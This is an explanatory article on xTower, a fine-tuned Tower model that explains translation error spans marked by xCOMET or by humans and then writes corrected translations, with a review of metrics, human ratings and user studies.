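# André Martins and xTower: explaining translation errors in plain language

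## How translation errors are marked before they are explained

xTower is an open large language model that explains the errors in a machine translation and then writes a corrected version. It takes in a source text, a machine translation of that text, and marks showing which words of the translation are wrong. It produces a few ordinary sentences about each marked stretch, followed by a new translation. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), in *XTOWER*, introduced the model. Its ten authors worked at Instituto de Telecomunicações and Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and at Unbabel, a translation company in the same city.

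Researchers had long scored machine translations automatically. COMET, a widely used neural metric, predicts the score that a human judge would give. A reader who sees a score of 0.6 knows that something is wrong but not where. xCOMET, a later metric introduced by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues in *XCOMET* (2023), also marks the faulty words. But the reader still has to work out what is wrong with them, which is hard for anyone who cannot read the source language. Before xTower, InstructScore did write explanations, but it mainly worked by comparing the translation with a human one, and its explanations served to improve its score. xTower can work without a human translation, and its explanations are meant for people to read.

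André Martins is the paper's last author, a position usually given to a project's senior researcher. At the time, he held posts at both Lisbon institutes and at Unbabel, and belonged to the Lisbon unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He had already worked on explanation with Marcos Treviso, xTower's first author. Their paper *The Explanation Game* (2020) treated an explanation as a message in which one party passes on a few words of the input and a second party uses them to guess a classifier's decision. In *The Inside Story* (2023), the two worked with several of xTower's other authors to study which words affect a translation metric's scores. Martins is also the last author of the xCOMET paper, and four people worked on both systems, so the detector and the explainer come largely from the same group.

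### Marking errors by hand

The xTower paper opens with a Portuguese sentence about a trip to Peru, where the writer tried a glass of mango juice and got a bad headache. The English translation begins "During my trip to turkey, I tried a glass of sleeve juice" and ends with "a really bad head pain". The two worst mistakes both come from ambiguous words. "Manga" means both mango and sleeve in Portuguese, and "peru", which the source sentence doesn't capitalize, means turkey, the bird.

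A professional translator checking this sentence under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) would highlight "turkey", "sleeve" and "head pain". The translator gives each highlighted stretch, called an error span, a severity (minor, major or critical) and a category, such as accuracy or fluency. A quality score is then calculated from the number of errors at each severity. In an older method, direct assessment, annotators give only an overall score from 0 to 100. Researchers now prefer MQM because it records where the errors are.

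Some automatic metrics need a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. Here it would contain "Peru" and "mango juice". COMET scores a machine translation using both the source and a reference, while CometKiwi, from the same family, uses only the source. Scoring without a reference is harder, but most users need it because they rarely machine-translate a text that someone has already translated.

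### How xCOMET marks errors

xCOMET scores the sentence and marks the errors with a single neural network. The translation goes in together with the source, the reference or both. A large pretrained encoder turns every subword (a short word or a piece of a longer one) into a vector of numbers. xTower's experiments use the version called XL, which has 3.5 billion parameters. A larger one, XXL, has 10.7 billion.

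Two small components, called heads, use the encoder's output. The first computes a single score for the whole sentence. The second gives each subword of the translation one of four labels: OK, minor, major or critical. Adjacent subwords with an error label then merge into one span, which takes the most severe of their labels. If "sleeve" were split into two subwords, one labelled minor and the other major, the whole word would be marked as a major error.

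From the spans xCOMET computes a penalty, *e*, using the severity weights of MQM:

*e* = minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical

The score that follows from the spans is

(25 − *e*) / 25, or 0 if *e* is 25 or more.

Suppose the second head labels "turkey" and "sleeve" as major errors and "head pain" as a minor one. Then *e* is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, and the score is 14/25, or 0.56. Five major errors bring the score to zero, and a sixth doesn't lower it further. The formula also ignores length, so a long paragraph with five major errors scores zero, just as a short sentence would.

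The span-based score is only part of xCOMET's final score. When a reference is available, the network runs three times, with the source alone, with the reference alone and with both. The sentence scores from those runs get weights of 1/9, 1/3 and 1/3, and the span-based score gets the remaining 2/9, so the marked words are not the full reason for a low score. In the XXL version, the span-based score correlates with the three sentence scores at between 0.77 and 0.82, although nothing in the design ensures that the two heads give consistent results. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the correlation comes from the shared encoder.

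Training balances the two jobs with a single setting, λ:

loss = (1 − λ) × sentence loss + λ × word loss

The sentence loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the human one. The word loss penalises wrong labels on subwords, with a separate weight for each severity. Training ran in three phases. In the first, the model learned only to predict sentence scores, from about a million direct assessments in 36 language pairs. This was a sensible start, because *The Inside Story* had found that metrics trained on such scores already capture word-level information that corresponds to MQM errors. The second phase used 176,000 MQM samples and set λ at 0.983, which put nearly all the weight on the labels. The third used about 25,000 very high-quality samples and cut λ to 0.055, to protect sentence scoring from any decline caused by the second phase.

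Critical errors are rare in human annotations, so the team also created artificial ones. For instance, they replaced a translation with an unrelated sentence or repeated a fragment of the translation up to ten times.

### How well xCOMET finds errors

The usual measure of a span detector is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that a human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's marked characters that the detector found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. If a human marks "sleeve" and the detector marks "sleeve juice", recall is 1, but only 6 of the detector's 12 marked characters are right, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

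On news translations from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), held yearly, xCOMET-XL reached an average F1 of 0.242 without references and 0.269 with them. GPT-4, which Guerreiro and colleagues prompted with five examples, reached 0.262. xCOMET was therefore close to the best general model of its day, but with both, most of the marks were still missing or in the wrong place.

xCOMET-XL looks much better at catching blatant errors. Guerreiro and colleagues took clean English translations and corrupted them, for example by swapping a number or a name or by adding a negation error. xCOMET-XL marked no errors in between 0.2% and 9.8% of the corrupted translations, depending on the corruption and the source language. This test is far easier, however, because any mark anywhere in the sentence counts as a success.

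xCOMET also tends to mark too much. Treviso and colleagues ran xCOMET-XL without references on 24,781 translations from WMT 2023, and it produced 108,507 spans where human annotators had marked 69,564. That is 4.4 spans per translation against 2.8. The surplus can grow much larger on good translations. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, looked at the translations that human judges had rated best at WMT 2025. xCOMET-XL marked 6.77 spans per paragraph in them, against 0.72 from a human, and it labelled as major or critical what humans had called minor. The ratio of nine to one overstates the general problem, because translations picked for their high human ratings are bound to carry few human marks. The same team found a blind spot in the other direction: fluent text in the wrong language could pass without any flags at all.

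Some of the surplus may be real errors that the human annotators of the WMT data missed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several sets of marks on the same translations. WMT's annotators had covered only 21% of the errors that highly skilled professional translators found. xCOMET-XXL and a detector based on GPT-4o covered 33–44% of them, and a separate group of human annotators covered 52%. Coverage doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that marks more text has an advantage.

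The broadest test came in 2025, when WMT held a contest in span detection across 16 language pairs and ran xCOMET as a baseline, this time with references. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report an average F1 of 12.1% for xCOMET-XL. The best submission, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that a Google team had trained for the job, reached 13.5%. For 14 of the pairs WMT had collected a second set of human marks, and these scored 47.5% against the first set. (That is the published average. The 14 individual scores in the same table average 40.0%.)

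The averages hide very large differences between languages. Here are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Translation direction | xCOMET-XL | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| English to Chinese | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| English to Russian | 11.3 | 26.4 |
| English to Icelandic | 24.8 | 38.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 14.5 | 78.0 |
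| English to Maasai | 15.8 | 93.4 |

Much of the human lead comes from cases like the last two rows. Some translation systems produced text in the wrong dialect or unrelated to the source, so annotators marked whole passages as wrong, and two annotators who both mark everything agree almost perfectly. Serbian and Bhojpuri also had whole-passage failures, including text in the wrong script or in a mix of languages. Without those four languages, the human average falls to about 27% and xCOMET-XL's to about 10%, a gap that is smaller in percentage points but still wide.

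xCOMET scored 0.242 in 2023 and 0.121 in 2025, but the scores come from different tests, so the drop doesn't show that xCOMET got worse. The 2023 test covers news in three language pairs, annotated with MQM. For 2025 the organisers deliberately chose texts that are hard to translate, used longer passages, and added speech transcripts, short stories and several languages new to the contest. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation, a lighter scheme in which they tend to mark fewer errors than with MQM. The 2025 calculation also counts overlapping errors on the same character separately, whereas the earlier one took only the best match. xCOMET scored lower in 2025 even though it had references, so the harder material probably accounts for much of the drop, but nobody has separated the effects.

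Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object to character-level F1 because it gives long spans more weight than short ones, although the length of an MQM error doesn't affect how serious it is. A single marked paragraph can outweigh dozens of marked words. This may be why Lavie and colleagues describe xCOMET as conservative, with an average precision of 19.4% and a recall of 12.4%, even though counts of its spans show that it marks too many. Perrella and colleagues match each predicted span with at most one human span, give partial credit for overlap, and count every span equally. When they rescored the two MQM language pairs of WMT 2025 this way, xCOMET-XL had a recall of 21.1%, a precision of 15.5% and an F1 of 17.5%. Recall is now higher than precision, which suggests that the model marks too much, though the choice of language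 pairs accounts for part of the change from the earlier scores.

Their work also better indicates how much agreement to expect between people. They warn that the repeated annotations of 2025 may sometimes come from the same annotator, which would inflate the human score. On older MQM data, which different people certainly marked, human annotators scored between 27.5% and 43.6% against one another. Prompted language models came close to these scores in some languages. From Chinese into English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40.0%, between the two human scores of 39.8% and 42.1%. From English into German, it trailed both humans by 4 to 12 points. Even a perfect imitation of one professional translator would score well under 50% against another, which makes xCOMET's low figures look less bad.

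The 2026 contest adopted the new measure, with extra weight for major errors. WMT (2026) listed xCOMET among its planned baselines, alongside much newer general models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to the WMT (2026) overview, the scores will not be comparable with those of 2025, because the human marks follow another new scheme and the references are now either edited machine translations or synthetic ones. The findings paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which is encouraging for detectors of roughly xCOMET's size.

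Treviso and colleagues built xTower to accept error spans from any source, so a better detector could replace xCOMET without retraining xTower. They tested it with spans marked by xCOMET and by humans, and annotators rated the explanations lower when the spans came from xCOMET.

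## How xTower learns to write explanations

A model learns to explain translation errors from examples of explained errors. MQM annotations include the errors but not the explanations, so Treviso and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write them. They then trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4, a method called distillation.

### Explanations from GPT-4

The team started with 33,442 machine translations from WMT 2022, in which human annotators had marked 63,188 error spans:

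| Translation direction | Translations | Error spans | Spans per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 8,815 | 14,174 | 1.6 |
| English to Russian | 10,996 | 22,508 | 2.0 |
| Chinese to English | 13,631 | 26,506 | 1.9 |

GPT-4 received each source text with its marked translation, then wrote an explanation for every marked span and a corrected translation. Half of the prompts also contained a reference translation, which can make an explanation more precise by showing the intended meaning. But a model that always had a reference might learn to copy it instead of working out the correction. Because the training data contains both kinds of prompt, xTower can work with or without a reference.

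The prompt gave GPT-4 each error and its severity but left out the MQM category, so GPT-4 had to work out whether the annotator had marked a word for its meaning, grammar or style.

Some of the resulting explanations are probably wrong, but Treviso and colleagues checked only "a few outputs" by hand and give no error rate. They also didn't ask annotators to rate GPT-4's explanations alongside xTower's, so it is unclear how much quality the smaller model lost.

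### The input and the output

The paper's sample prompt has a single error. In the English sentence, a group of people are wearing avalanche beacons. In the German translation, they are wearing avalanche signs. The input has four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | All were wearing avalanche beacons. |
| Translation | Alle trugen Lawinenschilder. |
| Marked translation | Alle trugen **Lawinenschilder** (error 1, major). |
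| Quality label | weak |

In the actual prompt, tags surround the marked word, and the opening tag gives the error's number and severity. When a translation has several errors, the numbers show which explanation belongs to which error. The quality label is weak, moderate, good, excellent or best, depending on the range the MQM score falls in. In automatic use, xCOMET supplies both the error marks and the score. Above the four parts is an instruction to explain each error and give a fully correct translation.

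According to the explanation at the start of the output, "Lawinenschilder" is a significant mistranslation that changes the meaning of the sentence, because it means "avalanche signs", while avalanche beacons are devices for finding people trapped under snow. The correction, "Alle trugen Lawinensuchgeräte", follows on a new line. Its last word literally means "avalanche search devices".

The most useful part for someone who knows no German is probably the translation of the wrong word back into English. The right German word appears only in the correction.

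The explanations for the trip to Peru are more uneven. The one for "sleeve" gives the cause of the mistake, the double meaning of "manga". The one for "turkey" includes the fact that Peru is a country in South America but omits the cause of the mistake, which is that "peru" is ambiguous too.

### Training TowerBase to imitate GPT-4

The smaller model is the 13-billion-parameter version of TowerBase. In *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) made it from Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained mostly on English text. They continued its training on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in ten languages, including German, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese. Two thirds of the tokens came from web text without translations, and one third came from sentences paired with their translations.

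Alves and colleagues then fine-tuned TowerBase on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation-related tasks, to create TowerInstruct. The tasks include finding error spans and correcting translations, but not explaining errors that are already marked.

Treviso and colleagues made xTower by fine-tuning TowerBase on GPT-4's explanations and corrections, together with the machine translation data from TowerBlocks. They trained one model for all the language pairs and kept TowerInstruct's settings, including four passes through the data. Only some of the training prompts contained worked examples, so users can prompt xTower with or without them.

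Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired answer. For GPT-4's answers, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer)

If the next word in GPT-4's explanation is "signs" and xTower gives it a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The loss doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so xTower learns to reproduce GPT-4's mistakes just as it does the correct explanations.

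### Why the explanations come before the correction

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. xTower writes its explanations before the correction, so they can influence it. Treviso and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. In the avalanche example, the words about finding people under snow could make the model more likely to choose "Lawinensuchgeräte".

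The same order lets a bad explanation spoil the correction. It also makes xTower slower for anyone who only wants a better translation. In the avalanche example, xTower writes 46 words of explanation for a three-word correction. The order alone doesn't prove that the model uses what it has written, and Treviso and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not faithfully represent the model's reasoning. Experiments are needed to test whether the explanations improve the corrections.

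### Why the detector is separate

xTower can work with any detector that can fill in the tags. Leaving out the MQM category helps, because xCOMET labels errors only by severity.

The detector's mistakes can affect xTower's explanations. xTower is prompted to explain every marked error, and the output format has no place for rejecting a mark, although an explanation can still say that the marked words are correct. xTower can therefore explain an error that doesn't exist. It doesn't explain errors that the detector misses, but its correction may still fix them, since it is instructed to produce a fully correct translation.

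Training did little to prepare xTower for an error-prone detector, because people made all the marks in the distillation data. The number of marks in training and testing differs most for English to German. The training translations had an average of 1.6 marks each. In the WMT 2023 data used for testing, human annotators made 4.2 marks per translation and xCOMET made 8.2, about five times as many as in training. This is partly because the test inputs were 4.5 times as long on average, and partly because xCOMET tends to mark too much.

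A possible remedy is to add translations marked by xCOMET to the training data and have GPT-4 point out the false alarms. Treviso and colleagues don't report trying this.

### InstructScore and LLMRefine

Two earlier systems, both from teams led by Wenda Xu, combined similar parts for different purposes. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric that compares a translation with a reference. The metric finds up to five errors and gives the location, type and severity of each, with an explanation. It subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. It doesn't use the source text. For the avalanche sentence, it would need a human translation into German, and its explanation would describe how the two German sentences differ.

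InstructScore also learned from GPT-4's explanations, but the errors were invented. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and a list of error types, and GPT-4 wrote a faulty version and explained each error. The advantage over xTower's method is that GPT-4 had introduced the errors itself, so it didn't have to guess what an annotator meant. However, invented errors may not resemble the ones real translation systems make.

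To deal with that, Xu and colleagues added a second round of training. InstructScore generated several explanations of the errors in each real system output, and GPT-4 checked each explanation for ten kinds of failure, such as referring to words that weren't in the translation. The best explanations became new training data. In a sample checked by human raters, the share of correct explanations rose from 75.6% to 86.1%.

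xTower's training had no such step. The InstructScore result suggests that a model can make many mistakes after imitating GPT-4 alone, although InstructScore was a smaller model with a different task.

*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) aims to improve translations and doesn't need explanations that people can read. Its detector works without a reference translation and gives the location, type and severity of each error. A language model uses these short labels to revise the translation, the detector checks the result, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. For "Lawinenschilder", the feedback might be just "major mistranslation", without an explanation of what a beacon is.

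A revision can also make a translation worse. LLMRefine replaces the old version with the new one with probability

*p* = min(1, *e*^((new score − old score) / 4*T*))

*T*, called the temperature, starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. A version with a higher score always replaces the old one. A revision that lowers the score by one point has a 73% chance of being accepted in the first round and a 45% chance in the tenth. For a drop of five points, the chance falls from 21% to 2%. Accepting some worse versions early on, a technique known as simulated annealing, helps when no single revision would improve the translation but a series of them might.

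Xu and colleagues also measured how much the labels help in a single round of revision. They used MetricX, another neural metric, on WMT 2022 translations in which their detector had found errors:

| Translation direction | Original | Revised on a plain request to improve | Revised with error labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 66.1 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| English to German | 77.0 | 77.1 | 78.6 |

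More than half of the gain from Chinese into English came without any labels, but labels accounted for almost all of the gain from English into German. Short labels can therefore be enough to improve a translation. Treviso and colleagues argue that full explanations can help further, but they didn't compare xTower with LLMRefine.

### Tower models after xTower

Tower's successors don't seem to have kept xTower's error explanations. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) introduced models with 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters that combine translation with general skills such as coding and mathematics. Martins is again the last author. The training data still covers post-editing and evaluating translations, but the team doesn't mention xTower or explaining marked errors. Nor do they mention explanations in the abstract of the final version, published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading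 language technology conference (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026).

The nearest equivalent comes in the last stage of Tower+'s training. The model compares two translations of the same text, writes an assessment and then picks the better one. As in xTower, the reasoning comes before the answer, but the reward depends only on the choice, so a poor assessment doesn't lower the reward if the model picks the right translation. A general model like Tower+ might be able to explain a marked error if asked, but Rei and colleagues didn't test this.

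xTower itself was still available in April 2025, when Sardine LAB's *xTower13B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered its weights in six files totalling about 26 GB. The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, permits only non-commercial use, and the terms of Llama 2 apply as well. In Unbabel's *Model Card for xTower13B*, the developers warn that xTower may make false statements. They also say that it may not perform well outside the three language pairs for which it learned to write explanations.

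## What translators thought of the explanations

Treviso and colleagues hired six people through the freelance site Upwork, at $24 an hour, to judge xTower's explanations. All were native speakers of German or Chinese who were fluent in English. Three worked on English to German and three on Chinese to English. The team calls them expert translators but gives no details of their professional experience. Nobody rated explanations for Hebrew to English, the other language pair in the test data.

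### How well the explanations matched the errors

The annotators first rated relatedness, which is how closely an explanation concerns the marked error. For each language pair, the team drew 50 translations with errors marked by humans and 50 with errors marked by xCOMET, for a total of 200 translations and 561 explanations. xTower wrote the explanations without a reference translation, but the annotators had one to check against.

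They moved a slider between 0 and 6. In the instructions from Treviso and colleagues, four points on the scale have descriptions:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely unrelated to the marked error |
| 2 | Somewhat related, but with significant parts missing |
| 4 | Mostly faithful, with few grammar mistakes or minor inconsistencies |
| 6 | Completely consistent with the error and its context, in correct grammar |

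Because grammar counts, an exact but clumsily worded explanation could lose points. The average scores were:

| Source of the marks | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| xCOMET | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Treviso and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "mostly" related to the errors. That fits the scores for human marks. The scores for xCOMET's marks fall between "somewhat" and "mostly", and these are the marks that xTower gets in automatic use. (The text of the paper puts them at around 3.2, but the table has 3.5 and 3.4.)

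xCOMET's many false alarms are the likely reason for the gap. Scores also fell slightly as the number of xCOMET marks in a translation rose, while the number of human marks made no difference.

The English to German sample has 2.8 explanations per translation, while a random draw from the test data, half with human marks and half with xCOMET's, should have about 6.2. The sample therefore seems to contain few heavily marked translations, so the score of 3.5 may be a little too high.

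To measure agreement, the team picked one annotator's score at random for each explanation and compared it with the average of the other two. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the explanations in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The main text gives 0.51 for English to German and 0.40 for Chinese to English, but the averages in the appendix are 0.48 and 0.33. The team doesn't explain the difference, but one calculation may have pooled the explanations for human and xCOMET marks, while the other averaged two separate correlations.

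Agreement was weakest, at 0.20, on the explanations of human-marked errors in Chinese-to-English translation. When annotators disagree this much, an average over many explanations can still be informative, but the score of any single explanation is quite uncertain.

### How helpful the good explanations were

Four of the six annotators then rated the helpfulness of 182 explanations, again on a scale up to 6. They answered two questions:

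| How much does the explanation help in ... | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| understanding the error? | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| writing a better translation? | 3.9 | 3.3 |

On the first question, a score above 4 means that the explanation clearly identifies the error and gives relevant details. The scores for writing a better translation are lower, perhaps because many explanations, as one annotator wrote, made the error very clear but "do not suggest a correction". The explanation about avalanche beacons doesn't suggest one either, though this may not matter much in practice, because the correction follows directly below.

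The helpfulness scores apply only to good explanations. The team left out all of xCOMET's marks and every explanation with a relatedness score below 4 to isolate the effect of accurate information. Someone who runs xTower on xCOMET's marks gets both good and bad explanations, and nobody measured how helpful that mixture is.

Some of the selected explanations still got low ratings. For Chinese to English, the standard deviation was 2.1 on both questions. Because the scale only goes up to 6, an average of 4.4 with that standard deviation means some ratings were below 2.

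Such ratings also call for caution for a more general reason. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people rated explanations of a model's predictions and then predicted how the model would respond to an altered input. The researchers found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions, though they note that this doesn't prove the two are unrelated. xTower's annotators only gave ratings. They could also read both languages, so they were better able to recognise a false explanation than the readers who need explanations most.

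### Good and bad explanations

Treviso and colleagues also sorted the explanations into four groups, depending on whether the marked words were really wrong and whether the explanation was good. They counted an explanation as good if its average relatedness score was at least 4.

| Marked words | Explanation | Share | Average relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | Accurate | 31.3% | 5.3 |
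| Really wrong | Inaccurate | 14.1% | 1.6 |
| Not wrong | Valuable | 27.8% | 5.3 |
| Not wrong | Worthless | 26.8% | 1.3 |

The team gives one example of each, all from English to German. The example of an accurate explanation concerns a headline about the Indian government withdrawing an appeal to hug cows on Valentine's Day. The translation kept "Indian Govt" in English, and xTower correctly suggested "Indische Regierung". Its explanation is questionable, though, because it attributes the error to German grammar and spelling rather than to untranslated words.

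The inaccurate explanation concerned a real error in punctuation. The sentence has the word "catchphrase" in quotation marks. German usually opens a quotation with a low mark, as the reference translation does, but the machine translation has straight ones. xTower generated an explanation that the quotation marks were correctly placed and the issue might be a minor stylistic preference.

When the marked words are fine, xTower's best response is to reject the mark. One translation rendered "agonize over guilt" as "Schuld zu quälen". xTower's explanation gave a preference for different phrasing as a possible reason for the mark, but described the German as correct and idiomatic.

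The worthless explanation is about the hyphen in "Balenciaga-Chef", which means the boss of the fashion house Balenciaga. The hyphen is normal German. xTower's explanation describes it as "not incorrect" but adds that it could seem awkward and make the job title less formal.

xTower's explanations for the quotation marks and "Schuld zu quälen" both concluded that the translation was fine. This was correct only for "Schuld zu quälen", but a reader who knows no German can't tell which explanation to believe.

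Overall, 59.1% of the explanations were good and 40.9% were bad. Treviso and colleagues put the bad ones at "over a quarter", but that counts only the worthless explanations of correct words and leaves out the 14.1% in which xTower explained a real error wrongly. When the marked words contained a real error, 69% of the explanations were good, compared with 51% when the marked words were correct.

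The team doesn't report how many of the marks in this analysis came from xCOMET. The four groups together average about 3.7 for relatedness, higher than the scores for xCOMET's marks alone, so the analysis probably includes human marks too. In fully automatic use, the share of good explanations would then be lower than 59.1%.

It is hard to say whether 59.1% is a good result, because the annotators didn't rate any other model's explanations. Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025) provide the nearest comparison in *TransEvalnia*. They prompted two much more capable general models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5, to write detailed evaluations of English-to-Japanese translations. Professional translators agreed with about 85% of the judgements on individual points, such as accuracy or terminology, and with 60–69% of the overall verdicts.

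These figures aren't comparable with xTower's. The models assessed every part of a translation on six points, including whether anything was missing or invented. Many of their judgements were probably that there was no problem, which is easy to agree with. xTower, by contrast, explains only words that a person or a program has marked as wrong.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

Even an accurate explanation may not give the actual reason for a mark. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. They discuss systems in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on written explanations, supplies the reasons. These reasons may sound very plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

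xCOMET and xTower are related in the same way. Nothing in xTower's input shows how xCOMET's network arrived at its marks, so xTower has to infer a reason from the source and the translation. Phrases such as "the error marking might suggest" are openly speculative.

In the example of the glass of "sleeve juice" from the trip to Peru, xTower's explanation that "manga" means both sleeve and mango is true and helps the reader. But xCOMET may have marked "sleeve" only because "sleeve juice" is a strange phrase in English, whatever the Portuguese word means. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants to fix the translation, but the explanation could seriously mislead a developer who wants to know why xCOMET makes its mistakes.

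The annotators' ratings can't show whether the explanations faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge this by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. On the relatedness scale, "faithful" means consistent with the marked error.

An experiment on xCOMET itself would be more informative. For example, researchers could keep the English sentence and replace the Portuguese one with one that unambiguously mentions a sleeve. If xCOMET still marked "sleeve", the double meaning of "manga" would probably not be the reason. Treviso and colleagues report no such test.

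Martins and his co-authors acknowledge that explanations may be unfaithful. They list "fluent but misleading explanations" as a risk to users' trust, and recommend monitoring the system and detecting hallucinations (statements with no basis in the input). According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), persuasive but unfaithful explanations can also hide the failures of language models in general, such as using evidence that doesn't support their answers.

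### Professional translators with highlighted errors

Two studies from 2025 looked at how people use feedback on translation errors and what they think of it. Neither tested xTower, but both included error marks from xCOMET-XXL, the larger version of xTower's error detector.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied professionals correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 who took part, 24 did the main editing, on a mixture of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. The others made preliminary corrections or judged the results. Each of the 24 worked with one of four versions of the text:

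- no highlights
- highlights from xCOMET-XXL
- highlights where the translation model had been uncertain
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed

None of the versions included explanations.

No kind of highlight consistently made editing faster. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights took up to twice as long to edit biomedical texts as they did without them, while the same proportion edited social media posts up to three times faster. With highlights, the Italian translators changed more than twice as much text, and the Dutch translators changed a third less.

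Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 critical errors, for instance by negating a statement, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Yet most translators found the highlights unhelpful, and some called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Highlights based on the earlier editors' changes were not noticeably more popular than the automatic ones, so translators might not like highlights from a more accurate detector any better. But each version had only three translators per language, so individual habits could easily obscure a difference.

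Sarti and colleagues suggest combining highlights with proposed edits that would justify them, which is close to what xTower offers. An explanation might quickly show a translator that a highlight is a false alarm, but it is also more text to read, and editing already took longer when more of the translation was highlighted. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because nobody in it saw an explanation.

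### Readers who can't check the translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested readers closer to those xTower could help most. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants imagined wanting to pass on COVID-19 guidelines to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 machine translations, they decided whether it was safe to share or whether someone bilingual should check it. Then they saw feedback on the translation and decided again. Half of the translations were safe to share.

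Each participant received one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw xCOMET's highlights, and a second saw a short assessment by Llama 3, a general language model from Meta. A third group saw the Spanish translated back into English. The fourth saw a table of questions about the text, with answers from the original beside answers from the back-translation.

| Feedback | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Changed from right to wrong | Helpfulness rating (1–5) |
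|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Llama 3 explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

All the gains except the one from highlights were statistically significant. One participant complained that a highlight "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean", which is the problem xTower's explanations are meant to solve. Every participant got a second look at the translation along with the feedback, and no group reconsidered it without feedback, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from the feedback.

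The explanations misled people more often than any other feedback. They led participants to correct 69 wrong decisions but also to abandon 48 right ones. In 31 of those 48 cases, the translation was fine and the participant had at first judged it safe to share. One participant who had found the explanations helpful wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish."

Participants rated the explanations just as helpful as back-translation and the question table, but the explanations improved their decisions only about half as much. This is a good reason to be cautious about xTower's helpfulness scores, which also come from people's opinions of the explanations.

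The results don't show how well xTower would do. Llama 3 assessed the whole translation in fewer than three sentences, without error marks to guide it. Accurate marks might help xTower write more specific explanations, but false alarms from xCOMET could give readers new reasons to distrust a good translation. Ki and colleagues also tested only one language pair, and most of the errors were artificial.

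## Whether explanations lead to better translations

A reader who can't tell whether an explanation is right may still benefit from the corrected translation that follows it. Treviso and colleagues tested xTower's corrections on the WMT 2023 data, mostly without giving the model reference translations. They scored the corrections with automatic metrics, mainly COMET, and didn't ask people to judge them.

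### Corrections and fresh translations

These are the COMET scores:

| | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| xTower's correction, xCOMET's marks | 81.3 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| xTower's correction, human marks | 81.3 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| TowerInstruct's correction, no marks or explanations | 81.4 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| xTower translating afresh | 82.2 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
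| GPT-3.5 Turbo translating afresh | 82.7 | 80.9 | 79.9 |

When xCOMET marks the errors, xTower's corrections score 1.0 to 2.9 COMET points higher than the original translations. The team cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about one point matches human judgement 90% of the time, so xTower probably improves the average translation.

It is much less clear that the explanations are responsible. TowerInstruct, xTower's sibling, was given only the source and the faulty translation and asked to correct it, which is ordinary automatic post-editing. Its scores are within 0.4 points of xTower's. Treviso and colleagues point out that xTower was trained on far less data and that its main purpose is to explain errors. That is a fair defence of the model, but the error marks and explanations still brought no visible advantage over a plain request.

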